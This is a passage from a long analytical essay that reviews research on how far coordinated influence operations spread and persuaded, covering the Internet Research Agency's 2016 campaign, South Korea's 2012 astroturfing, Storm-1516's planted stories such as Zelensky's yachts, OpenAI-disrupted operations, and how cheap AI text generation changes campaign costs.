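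The method probably underestimates the trending list's effect overall. When the BJP's main account, which had more than 17 million followers, tweeted a hashtag, the researchers counted all those followers as having seen it in that tweet, although many must have missed it. They also could not count people who saw a trend and only liked or retweeted a post about it. Some errors inflate the estimate instead, since Twitter's main feed may have shown the hashtag to people who followed nobody using it. One of the paper's four authors was a paid consultant to Twitter during its revision.

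The list did bring in people the campaigns would otherwise have missed. Users who apparently found a hashtag there were less active and had fewer connections than those who learned of it from contacts. In India, though, the first group introduced it to about 40% of their followers, compared with 20% for the second, because fewer of their followers had already seen it.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a handoff from seeded to organic spread on Twitter. The Turkish operators had deleted their tweets by the time most people saw the trend, so the seeding had effectively stopped. Real users kept tweeting the hashtags, and Schlessinger and colleagues attribute much of the hashtags' use to spread among contacts. But Twitter was still promoting each hashtag after the operators had finished, and they did not estimate whether every new user brought in at least one more. The median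 Turkish hashtag also drew only 693 tweets, while the average was about 7,200 because a few did extremely well.

### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election

Researchers usually have no leaked instructions or deleted tweets to identify the organisers' accounts, so they have to look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) used this approach for the month before the UK general election of December 2019. The researchers compared which tweets the most active retweeters had shared, giving more weight to obscure tweets, and labelled the accounts in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated. Of 205,277 retweeters, 1,192 received this label. The researchers then traced 49,331 tweets by other people that at least one of these accounts had retweeted.

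| Average per account | Coordinated | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the original author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Delay before retweeting | 259 minutes | 354 minutes |
| Further users who retweeted from the account | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts therefore sat slightly closer to the start of cascades and reacted faster. The two findings are not fully independent. Twitter's data identify only a tweet's original author, so Cinelli and colleagues assumed that each person had retweeted the most recent share by an account they followed. When an account retweets early, fewer accounts have shared the tweet before it, so this method will tend to place it near the start.

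The coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of big ones. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and 82% of the others were downstream of them. In another, 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated, and no ordinary user was downstream of them. Even the first case does not prove that the coordinated accounts caused the spread, because the people downstream might have found the tweet some other way.

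Cinelli and colleagues also counted mixed links, which connect a coordinated account with an ordinary one. The share of mixed links rose with the coordinated share of a cascade, but levelled off once both reached about 50%. The researchers conclude that adding coordinated accounts beyond this point brings no further benefit.

That figure is a share of the people who had already retweeted a message, whereas critical mass is a share of everyone who could take it up, so the figure is not a tipping point. Coordinated accounts may make up 80% of a cascade simply because hardly anyone else was interested. The researchers also did not vary the number of coordinated accounts or observe what happened without them, so they could not tell whether adding more would have changed the outcome.

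Random linking could produce much of the pattern. If a fraction x of accounts is coordinated and links form at random, a fraction 2x(1 − x) of the links will be mixed, joining a coordinated account to an ordinary one. That gives 18% mixed links when 10% of accounts are coordinated and 50% when half are. The curve that Cinelli and colleagues fitted to their data, 0.578(1 − e^(−3.1x)), gives 15% and 46%. Above one half, random linking predicts a decline, but the fitted curve keeps rising. One likely reason is that the original author was always an ordinary user, so every coordinated account that retweeted directly from the author added a mixed link. Such links record ordinary users reaching coordinated accounts, whereas an organiser wants coordinated accounts to reach ordinary users.

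The label "coordinated" also does not mean an account was fake. Party activists who retweet the same candidates every day will look alike, as will the fans of a band. The BJP's volunteers would probably have qualified too. The method always selects the most similar 1% of pairs, so it would label accounts coordinated even in a debate where nobody had organised anything. Cinelli and colleagues treat coordination, fakery and harm as separate matters.

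Two later studies examined how well placed these accounts were. They defined influence as the number of ordinary users who retweeted directly from a coordinated account. *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades* (Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) found that the accounts' influence was close to what they would have had in random positions. In the biggest cascades, only about 1% of accounts were coordinated. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) then calculated the most influence that the same number of accounts could have had in each cascade. In larger cascades, the real accounts often had only about 10% of that maximum.

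The 2026 paper also covers state-backed campaigns whose accounts the platform had identified and removed. The researchers simulated a message spreading from each campaign's accounts through a network of past retweets, giving each user who received it a 30% chance of passing it along each link. They compared the result with a simulation that started from the same number of users in the most densely connected part of the network. The campaign accounts did better than these central users in most of the Iranian campaigns and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, but generally worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai ones. The number of accounts had no clear relation to how well a campaign did in this comparison.

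The contrast with the UK may mean that the British accounts were ineffective, or that the similarity method picked out the wrong ones. The simulations measure how well placed the state-backed accounts were, not how far their messages spread. The 30% chance that a user would pass a message on was an assumption. Other values led to similar comparisons, but the real rate is unknown.

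## The Internet Research Agency and the 2016 US election

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company based in St Petersburg, ran fake American social media accounts before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers studying its campaign can go beyond simulations because they have survey answers from people whose feeds contained its posts, estimates of how many later posts it caused, and reports of protests it organised.

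The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* is the fullest official account. The committee concluded that the IRA acted at the Kremlin's direction to help Trump and harm Clinton, and more broadly to set Americans against one another. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to President Vladimir Putin, funded the IRA. In 2015 it had an estimated 400 employees, often called trolls, who worked 12-hour shifts. Its American department had more than 80 staff by July 2016. The wider project, which also ran operations inside Russia and elsewhere, had a budget of about $1.25 million a month.

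| Platform | Accounts or pages | Posts | Likes, shares, comments and similar | People reached, by the company's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 81 pages | over 60,000 | 76.5 million | up to 126 million |
| Instagram | 133 accounts | over 116,000 | 187 million | 20 million |
| Twitter | over 3,800 accounts | 8.5 or 10.4 million | 72 million | no comparable figure |

The committee gives two different totals for tweets, and more than half of the tweets were in Russian. Some of its advisers thought the Instagram estimate of 20 million people was too low. The IRA spent only about $100,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements over two years, although early press reports concentrated on advertising. About a quarter of the advertisements were never shown to anyone, and 56% of the views came after the election.

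### What the reach figures leave out

Facebook estimated that 126 million Americans may have come across at least one IRA post between 2015 and 2017. Many of those posts had no obvious political content. The IRA's "Army of Jesus" page, which had over 216,000 followers, mostly published devotional messages. The committee lists six of the page's posts from the two weeks before the election. Five are about faith, and the sixth falsely claims that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. Facebook's estimate includes people who saw only the devotional posts. Across the campaign, about 7% of Facebook posts, 18% of Instagram posts and 6% of tweets named either candidate.

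Shares are better evidence of organic spread. Facebook users shared the IRA's posts 30.4 million times, or about 500 times per post. But the total does not show whether posts spread from friend to friend. The pages had 3.3 million followers, so an average of nine shares per follower would account for nearly all the shares, even if nobody reshared a friend's post. To keep spreading without further seeding by the IRA, a post would have needed a reproduction number of at least 1 among people who received it from someone other than the IRA.

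The IRA also kept seeding until the platforms removed its known accounts in 2017. After election day, its activity rose by 59% on Facebook, 52% on Twitter and 238% on Instagram. The totals therefore cannot show whether real users would have kept spreading the messages without the IRA.

### Exposure and attitudes on Twitter

The best evidence on belief comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The study covered 1,496 American Twitter users who answered surveys between April and late October 2016 and reported after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election, from every account these users followed, and searched them for tweets by accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

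About 63% of respondents had at least one such tweet in their feed, which suggests about 32 million American users did. Researchers at Clemson University, whose work the Senate Intelligence Committee cites, counted 1,311 IRA accounts that tweeted in English between mid-2015 and the end of 2017. These seed accounts equaled about 0.003% of the 51 million Americans on Twitter. By election day, retweets from ordinary accounts made up 75% to 80% of exposures. One retweet by a popular user can put a post in thousands of feeds, so this share does not imply a reproduction number near 1.

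Most people saw very little of the campaign. The most exposed 1% of respondents had 70% of all exposures to Russian accounts, and the top 10% had 98%. The study's totals imply that the top 1%, about 15 people, had an average of some 140 Russian tweets a day in their feeds, while the least exposed 90% had about ten each over the whole eight months. In the last month, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans, most of whom presumably supported Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

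Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more. The surveys covered eight policy issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, as well as general ideology and how far apart people thought the candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these views. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

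The estimate for voting is also close to zero, but less precise. The observed exposure was associated with a net shift towards Trump of −0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest. His margin in Michigan was smaller, but Wisconsin is still a reasonable test because Clinton's shortest route to the presidency required winning Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together.

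A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a net shift of 0.78 points could move the margin among Twitter users by almost 1.6 points. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the largest plausible effect on the national margin would be about 0.3 points. IRA tweets are therefore unlikely to have decided the election by persuading the people who saw them, although a small effect remains possible.

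The study has other limits. The researchers knew which tweets were in users' feeds but not which ones people read, and they did not assign exposure at random. The results also depend heavily on a few people with very high exposure. If the same tweets had gone mainly to undecided voters, the relationship might have been different. The study did not cover Facebook, Instagram or the theft of Democratic emails.

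### How many later posts the trolls caused

In *Who Let The Trolls Out*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) estimated how far links tweeted by Russian accounts spread, which survey answers cannot show. They collected posts containing the same links from the rest of Twitter, Reddit, the far-right-friendly network Gab and /pol/, a politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan. They separately analysed The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Trump supporters. The data covered 48,497 links and about 2.1 million posts from 2016 to 2018.

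Their method uses Hawkes processes, which are models in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Earthquakes are a common example, because one makes aftershocks more likely. For a given link, the model can be written as

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σ Wⱼₖ g(t − tᵢ).

Here λₖ(t) is the rate at which community k posts the link at time t. The background rate μₖ covers posts with no cause inside the data, such as those by people who found the link on a news site. The sum runs over all earlier posts, where tᵢ is the time of post i and j is the community it appeared in. Wⱼₖ is the average number of posts in k that one post in j directly triggers, and g describes how this influence is spread over time.

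After fitting the model, the researchers can divide the credit for each post among its possible sources. Suppose that when someone posts a link on Reddit, the background rate contributes one expected post an hour, a recent Gab post contributes two, and a recent troll tweet contributes one. The Reddit post then has a 25% chance of having come from the background, 50% from the Gab post and 25% from the troll tweet. The Gab post may also have come from a troll, so the researchers trace the credit back to the community where each chain began. They then add up the credit over all posts to get the trolls' share.

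By this estimate, Russian trolls caused 1.29% of the posts of these links on the rest of Twitter, 1.9% on Gab and 1.08% on /pol/. These percentages cover only links that the trolls had also posted, so the trolls caused a far smaller share of all posts on those platforms. Other Twitter users, in turn, caused about 7% of the trolls' own posts of the links, and Reddit users caused about 4%.

The same team has described the trolls' influence very differently in two papers. *Disinformation Warfare* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018), based on 27,000 tweets by about 1,000 Russian accounts, called the effect minor except for links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. *Who Let The Trolls Out*, which covers more accounts, called the trolls "extremely influential and efficient" on Twitter. That description refers partly to an efficiency figure of 10.4%, or about one later tweet on the rest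 of Twitter for every ten troll tweets with these links.

That figure is probably much too low. Zannettou and colleagues had the trolls' full archive, but only a 1% sample of everyone else's tweets. If the other 99% behaved like the sample, each troll tweet caused about ten later tweets instead of a tenth of one. This correction is rough because the model's estimates of who influenced whom may be wrong when most posts are missing. Even ten later tweets would not show that the spread had become self-sustaining, because the troll might have triggered nearly all of them directly.

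Timing is also imperfect evidence of cause. If a troll and an ordinary user both react to a news story, and the troll posts first, the model may count the troll's post as the cause of the user's. Many of the links also had little to do with the US election. The websites the Russian accounts linked to most often were mainly in Russian.

Images may have spread somewhat better. *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019) applied the same method to images and attributed 2.3% of those on Gab and 1.8% of those on The_Donald to Russian trolls. Other Twitter users accounted for 8% and 3.6%, but there were far more of them.

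These estimates don't measure agreement. Iranian trolls, whose accounts mostly opposed Trump, had their largest estimated influence on The_Donald, where they caused 1.52% of the posts containing links they had shared. Trump's supporters may have posted some of those links to mock them, and other links may have been about subjects on which the supporters and the trolls agreed.

### Real protesters in Houston

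The IRA also persuaded Americans to act. Its "Heart of Texas" page advertised a rally to "Stop Islamization of Texas" outside an Islamic centre in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. Its "United Muslims of America" page advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither page's advertisements mentioned the other event. Real people came to both and stood on opposite sides of the street. The Texas Tribune (2017) reports that the encounter led to confrontation and verbal attacks.

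Turnout was small, at nearly 100 for the two sides together, according to ThinkProgress' *Organizers behind armed white supremacist protest in Houston revealed as Russian*. Middle East Forum's *Russia trolls stoked anti-Muslim sentiment before election* reports that Senator Richard Burr, the committee's chairman, said nearly 15,000 people had seen the advertisements. At most about one in 150 of them turned up, and probably fewer, since some protesters must have heard about the rallies in other ways. The pages eventually had more than 250,000 and 325,000 followers, though not all of them lived near Houston.

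The advertisements cost $200, or about two dollars per protester, excluding the wages of the staff who had built up the pages. The protest seems to have been cheaper than usual. RBC, a Russian news outlet, estimated that the IRA spent about $80,000 to support 100 American activists who organised around 40 protests, or about $2,000 per protest. Activists who took this money were closer to seeds than to organic supporters, even if they did not know who was paying them.

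Facebook identified at least 130 events that the IRA's pages had promoted. About 62,500 users said on Facebook that they would attend one, but nobody counted how many did. The Washington Examiner's *Russia tried to get Texans, Muslims to ‘battle in the streets’* quotes a protester in Houston as saying that Heart of Texas, the event's supposed organiser, had promoted it, "but we didn't see one of them".

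An invented group can therefore bring real people onto the street without any local organiser. This behaviour was copied or invited, and it required no new belief. People who spend a Saturday protesting for or against a mosque probably already had strong views about Islam. The advertisements gave them a time, a place and opponents to confront.

### Whether the campaign changed the result

In the 2018 book *Cyberwar*, the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson made the best-known case that Russian interference mattered. Much of the book concerns emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from Democrats. After WikiLeaks published them, reporters used them for stories and debate moderators used them for questions, so the emails could influence people who had never seen an IRA post. Jamieson also argued that the trolls addressed groups whose turnout was important to Trump. Fewer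 than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

The Twitter study cannot refute the argument about news coverage, because it compares people with more and less exposure to Russian tweets, and a news story that influenced both groups equally would not affect the comparison. But influence through news coverage depended on genuine stolen documents and professional journalists, so it provides little evidence of how many fake accounts a campaign needs. The IRA posted nearly 18,000 tweets on 6 October 2016, the day before WikiLeaks began publishing emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, but investigators have not established a connection.

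A more serious gap in the evidence about the trolls is their effect on turnout. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the IRA targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and the committee's advisers identified messages that urged them to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. Five of the IRA's ten most popular Instagram accounts addressed Black audiences. On Twitter, strong Republicans had most of the exposure, but this may not be true of Instagram. Eady and colleagues found no sign that exposure to Russian tweets made Clinton supporters more likely to abstain or choose a third party. Since few Democrats had much exposure, this is weak evidence about a campaign aimed at them on other platforms.

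Judging by research on ordinary campaigning, a large effect is unlikely. Eady and colleagues report that political advertisements in experiments typically change vote choice by less than one percentage point, even when professionals have designed and targeted the message. The IRA did not use Facebook's more precise targeting tools. Its staff believed they had succeeded. One described opening a tiny bottle of champagne on the morning after the election and saying, "We made America great." An expert witness told the Senate that Russia had run the most effective influence campaign in history, but neither this statement nor the staff member's is a measurement of the effect on votes.

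There is strong evidence that tweets from IRA accounts persuaded few people to change their vote. There is too little evidence to say whether the IRA's Facebook and Instagram posts affected turnout. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so to weaken their trust in elections. Journalists and politicians kept that belief circulating long after the platforms had removed the accounts.

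### South Korea's intelligence service in 2012

Four years earlier, South Korea's National Intelligence Service secretly used Twitter to support Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate for president. Prosecutors counted more than 1.2 million messages, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *South Korean Spy Agency Allegedly Tried To Influence Presidential Vote* (2013). Because the operation was domestic, its agents did not have to imitate a foreign culture. Court records later identified many of the accounts.

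Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) used a list of 1,008 accounts from those records in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*. The accounts were easier to recognise by their similarity to one another than by anything unusual about each one. The researchers attribute this to a principal-agent problem, in which people doing a task for an employer don't share the employer's motivation. Agents who only pretend to be enthusiastic citizens have little reason to write anything original, so they tend to repeat themselves and one another.

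Keller and colleagues used these patterns to find more suspected accounts, then examined how much attention the whole group had received from other users. Park won by about 3.5 percentage points, but the researchers concluded that the accounts had only a limited impact on political discussion on Twitter.

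## Planted stories that reached newspapers and officials

A campaign needs far fewer accounts if a journalist, celebrity or politician repeats its message, because these people already have the audience that the organiser would otherwise have to build. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, who was then investigating influence operations for OpenAI, as saying that AI helps organisers produce and translate more material but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. They still have to put the material in front of people in a way that seems credible, which a newspaper article or a senator's remark can do for a whole country.

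### The Breakout Scale

In 2020 Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, divided influence operations into six categories according to where their messages had spread.

| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media repeat the message |
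| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Investigators can assign a category while an operation is still running, using only what they can observe. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that few of the operations OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2. One campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put it in Category 1 because it stayed on X and hardly anyone responded. The Russian front institute IBI reached the low end of Category 3, although most of its posts had few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

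The categories record who repeated a message, not how many people saw it, believed it or went on repeating it. An operation that got a little-read article into a national newspaper would rank higher than one that started a rumour millions of people shared on several platforms. The scale also treats a single burst of attention the same as a handoff.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a different objection. It argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral, but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. Its example is a commercial service, reported by Anthropic in April 2025, that used fake personas to promote its clients' political messages. Anthropic said that investigators needed new ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of a community. A persona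 that spends a year in one forum would stay in Category 1 even if it changed most members' views. The paper proposes a framework that also covers private conversations between people and AI systems, integration into communities, and information that AI models have absorbed.

### How much discussion real news articles cause

News coverage is hard to study because editors choose stories that people already want to talk about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading American news outlets to randomize when certain articles appeared. Forty-eight mostly small outlets took part, 33 in the main experiment and the rest in trial runs.

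The main experiment had 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. In each round, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and each prepared an article. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and chose one at random. The outlets published the articles in that week, usually on the Tuesday, and carried on as normal in the other. The researchers estimated the articles' effect by comparing the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

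On average, the outlets published about three more articles in the chosen week, and Americans wrote 13,166 more posts, or about 4,500 per article. This was an increase of roughly 10% over the week. The better-known figure of 62.7% divides the week's extra posts by the volume of an average day. Discussion rose by 19.4% on the first day, when about 3,300 more people than usual took part. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day, so even genuine coverage in several outlets did not start a self-sustaining discussion.

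The articles also moved the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points toward the views they expressed. This may be because people who already agreed with an article became more willing to speak up, and King and colleagues do not claim that anyone changed their mind.

These were real articles, and the outlets promoted them to their own readers in the usual way. An organiser who planted three ordinary articles in similar outlets would probably have a smaller effect. Some planted stories could exceed the figure, though, because the researchers mostly chose quiet weeks and small outlets. They found a one-day rise of more than 300% in posts about water quality and related issues after a New York Times report on fracking and drinking water, but had no randomised comparison for it. A scandalous invented story may also get more attention than a sober article about energy policy.

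### The story of Zelensky's yachts

In late 2023, a Russian campaign used a series of such inventions to turn Western opinion against Ukraine. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, traced 12 of its stories and called the method narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. It has three stages. In placement, a false story first appears. In layering, it moves to sources that seem more credible. In integration, credible sources endorse it and real users spread it widely. Microsoft later named the campaign Storm-1516, according to Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, where Linvill and Warren work. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that Western officials believe Russian military intelligence backs the campaign.

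One story began with a video on a YouTube channel that had no other videos. It claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had secretly bought two yachts for $75 million through the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir. Naming the Shefirs made the claim more plausible because ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, had reported on their real ties to Zelensky in the Pandora Papers, its investigation of offshore finance.

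The Islander, a website listed as Irish, published the story on 21 November 2023. The Senegalese site Senenews followed on 23 November and DC Weekly on 24 November. DC Weekly looked like a Washington news outlet, but its reporters were invented and it took nearly all its articles from other sites, using AI to rewrite some. Linvill and Warren found that DC Weekly had shared an internet address with websites belonging to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan denies any ties to the Russian government. The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025).

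Within a month of the video, more than 40,000 English-language posts about the yachts had appeared on X, Reddit and other platforms. One post with 4.2 million views named The Islander as its source, so DC Weekly may have added little in this case. Linvill and Warren say nobody can measure the site's contribution with confidence. The 40,000 posts include some from the campaign's own accounts and some from people debunking the story. But almost all of them depended on the planted story because nobody had been discussing Zelensky's yachts before, as Linvill points out in Old Gold & Black's *Disinformation in the digital space*. Most other campaigns promote subjects that people already discuss, which makes their effect much harder to isolate.

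The claim soon reached Congress. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it, and JD Vance, then a senator, suggested on a podcast that supporters of aid would cut Americans' benefits so that Zelensky's ministers could buy bigger yachts. Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts* reports both reactions, along with the BBC's finding that a website with Russian links was behind the story. Brokers for the yachts denied the sale. According to Raw Story's *Zelensky had to smack down debunked conspiracy theories at Capitol Hill meeting*, Senator Thom Tillis said that Zelensky had to answer the claim when he met members of Congress.

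This is at least Category 5 on Nimmo's scale. Congressional leaders were postponing a decision on aid to Ukraine at the time, but there is no evidence that the yacht story was the reason. Vance mentioned the yachts while explaining why he opposed aid, so the story may have only illustrated a view he already held. The second-hand account of the meeting with Zelensky is slightly better evidence of belief, though it covers only one conversation. It suggests that some members took the claim seriously or that he expected them to.

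The fact-checkers at Logically Facts rejected the story on 1 December 2023 and the Associated Press did so on 4 December, but it was still circulating on Instagram the following February, when Swann checked it again for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts*. Real people may have been keeping it in circulation by then, but that would be hard to establish without knowing when the campaign stopped promoting it and whether the number of new posts was rising or falling.

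### The same method with very different results

The other 11 stories went through similar steps. Most started with a supposed witness on a little-used social media account, then appeared on small news sites, many of them African or Arabic, and on DC Weekly. But the number of posts varied widely from story to story.

| Planted story | English-language posts, at least |
|---|---|
| Prince Andrew abused children in Ukraine | 40,000 |
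| Zelensky bought two yachts | 40,000 |
| Zelensky's wife spent $1.1 million at Cartier | 20,000 |
| Hamas thanked Ukraine for weapons | 6,000 |
| Her foundation trafficked children | 4,000 |
| The US was preparing a refuge for Zelensky | 2,000 |
| Six other stories | 25 to 850 each |

All of these stories were false. Going by the minimum figures, the top three account for almost 90% of the posts. Some of the later stories had only a week or two to spread before Linvill and Warren published their report, but a story from early November about a murderer in Brussels had longer and still got only about 35 posts. Any single story planted this way is therefore likely to spread little, though an organiser who plants a dozen has a fair chance that one will spread widely. The yacht story drew about three times as many posts as the articles in the American news experiment added, but the comparison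 is loose because the yacht story's count covers more platforms and a longer period.

The Cartier story suggests that the campaign needed few accounts on social media. On 3 October 2023, one apparently fake account promoted the story in about a dozen replies to right-leaning influencers. The next day, one of those influencers posted a thread about the story that drew nearly 750,000 views. That influencer may have seen the story elsewhere, since more than three dozen Russian news sources published it on 4 and 5 October, and the Russian embassy in London also posted it. Counting only fake accounts would therefore greatly understate the seeding. Linvill and Warren conclude that the campaign probably used fake accounts, "but not at scale".

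They compare this method with a Soviet campaign from 1983. An Indian newspaper that the KGB had created published a letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the AIDS virus came from a US military laboratory. Soviet agents then cited the letter in further propaganda. A 2006 study found that as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS had come from a government laboratory. The Soviet Union had collapsed 15 years earlier, so the belief did not need its original organiser to survive. But the study cannot show how many people would have believed it without the campaign. The Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, had given Black Americans reason to distrust the authorities.

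AI chatbots have also repeated some Storm-1516 stories. Euromaidan Press reports that in March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard found four leading chatbots stating as fact that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a scene the Storm-1516 campaign had staged for a video. A chatbot can repeat a claim long after people have stopped sharing it. The audit did not measure how many users asked about the effigy or believed the answer, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

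### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more campaigns that used ChatGPT and tried to take advantage of the press's credibility. OpenAI named the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented director called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

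The campaign also circulated fakes. Johnson describes a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Fact-checkers at Lupa Media investigated the video in March. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government denied this. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, making it the first operation at that level that the company had disrupted.

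A denial shows that officials knew about a claim and thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it. Even if only one in a hundred La Paz residents believed the recording, the government would have had good reason to respond, because thousands of people might have started hoarding water. A denial also brings the claim to people who had not heard it, so an operation's opponents can help it reach a higher category. The public accounts of Dark Clark cite fact-checks and denials as evidence of its impact, rather than opinion surveys or counts of posts over time, and they do not show whether the water rumour kept spreading after the government responded.

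Some of the other evidence comes from the operators themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that they said they had got news outlets to pick up false stories. Like the South Korean agents of 2012, they worked for an employer and had an incentive to exaggerate their success. Outsiders can at least verify a fact-check or a government statement.

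*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators also tricked schools into holding events that they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. As with the Houston protests, the organiser got real people to act. But the schools were deceived about what they were taking part in, so their cooperation is not evidence of their views on Ukraine.

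Bogus Bylines got much more material into the press. Its operators used at least seven invented journalists to offer articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of them. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions on social media, and the large numbers of comments that the operators posted also got little attention. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 4 because real outlets had carried its articles, but there is no sign that readers began spreading them on their own.

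In the American experiment, by contrast, three articles led to thousands of posts. One likely reason for the difference is that the American outlets published together in quiet weeks, whereas the Iranian articles competed with worldwide coverage of a war. The measurements also differ. King and colleagues counted all posts about a policy area, including those by people who never mentioned the articles. Nobody randomised when the Iranian articles appeared, so a small rise in discussion of the war could have gone unnoticed. The lack of reactions is good evidence against a self-sustaining cascade, but it is weaker evidence about belief, because the articles may have persuaded some readers who did not react publicly.

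### Inflated view counts before the 2026 midterms

A story can also appear to have spread beyond the accounts that planted it when it has not. In September 2026, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported on 16 videos in which fake versions of American celebrities urged people not to vote for Democrats. The videos carried the CNN logo and ended by asking viewers to share them. Researchers at the Antibot4Navalny project attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian network of fake accounts.

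Some of the network's posts on X gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, and they had almost no likes or reposts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), citing an investigation by Bloomberg, reports that fake engagement had inflated the figures. If real people had been sharing the videos, the views would have kept rising. The false counts might have made the videos more attractive to real viewers, as false download counts did for some songs in Music Lab, but the small number of reposts suggests that this rarely happened.

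The campaign still reached the news. Bloomberg covered the false view counts, and two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees told Politico about a classified report on Russian interference in the election. All this coverage warned readers about the campaign. It drew attention to the videos, perhaps from more people than had seen them on X, but gave readers little reason to believe them.

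Storm-1516 was active before the same election. On 20 October, videos baselessly accusing James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault appeared on X, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers from Clemson and the investigations firms Graphika and Alethea attributed the videos to Storm-1516. The videos were not part of the Matryoshka network, which had fake views, so their views may have been real. But the view count alone doesn't show whether the accusation reached a million voters.

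## What cheap AI generation changes

People wrote most of the posts and ran most of the accounts in the campaigns described so far. Language models can now do much of this work, so an organiser can afford many more seeds. Whether that makes a handoff more likely depends on which costs have fallen and whether AI also reduces the seeding share needed in a group.

### Writing, accounts, audience and trust

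An organiser needs text, accounts to post it from, an audience, and enough trust for that audience to take the accounts seriously. AI has had very different effects on how hard each of these is to get.

Organisers of influence campaigns used to have to pay people to write their text. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) had a monthly budget of about $1.25 million and an estimated 400 employees, or roughly $3,000 per employee, although the two figures may not cover the same operations. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that researchers still debate what the IRA achieved, but not how large an organisation it needed. A language model can replace most of that labour. Organisers can download open models for free and run them on their own hardware, so they pay only for computing.

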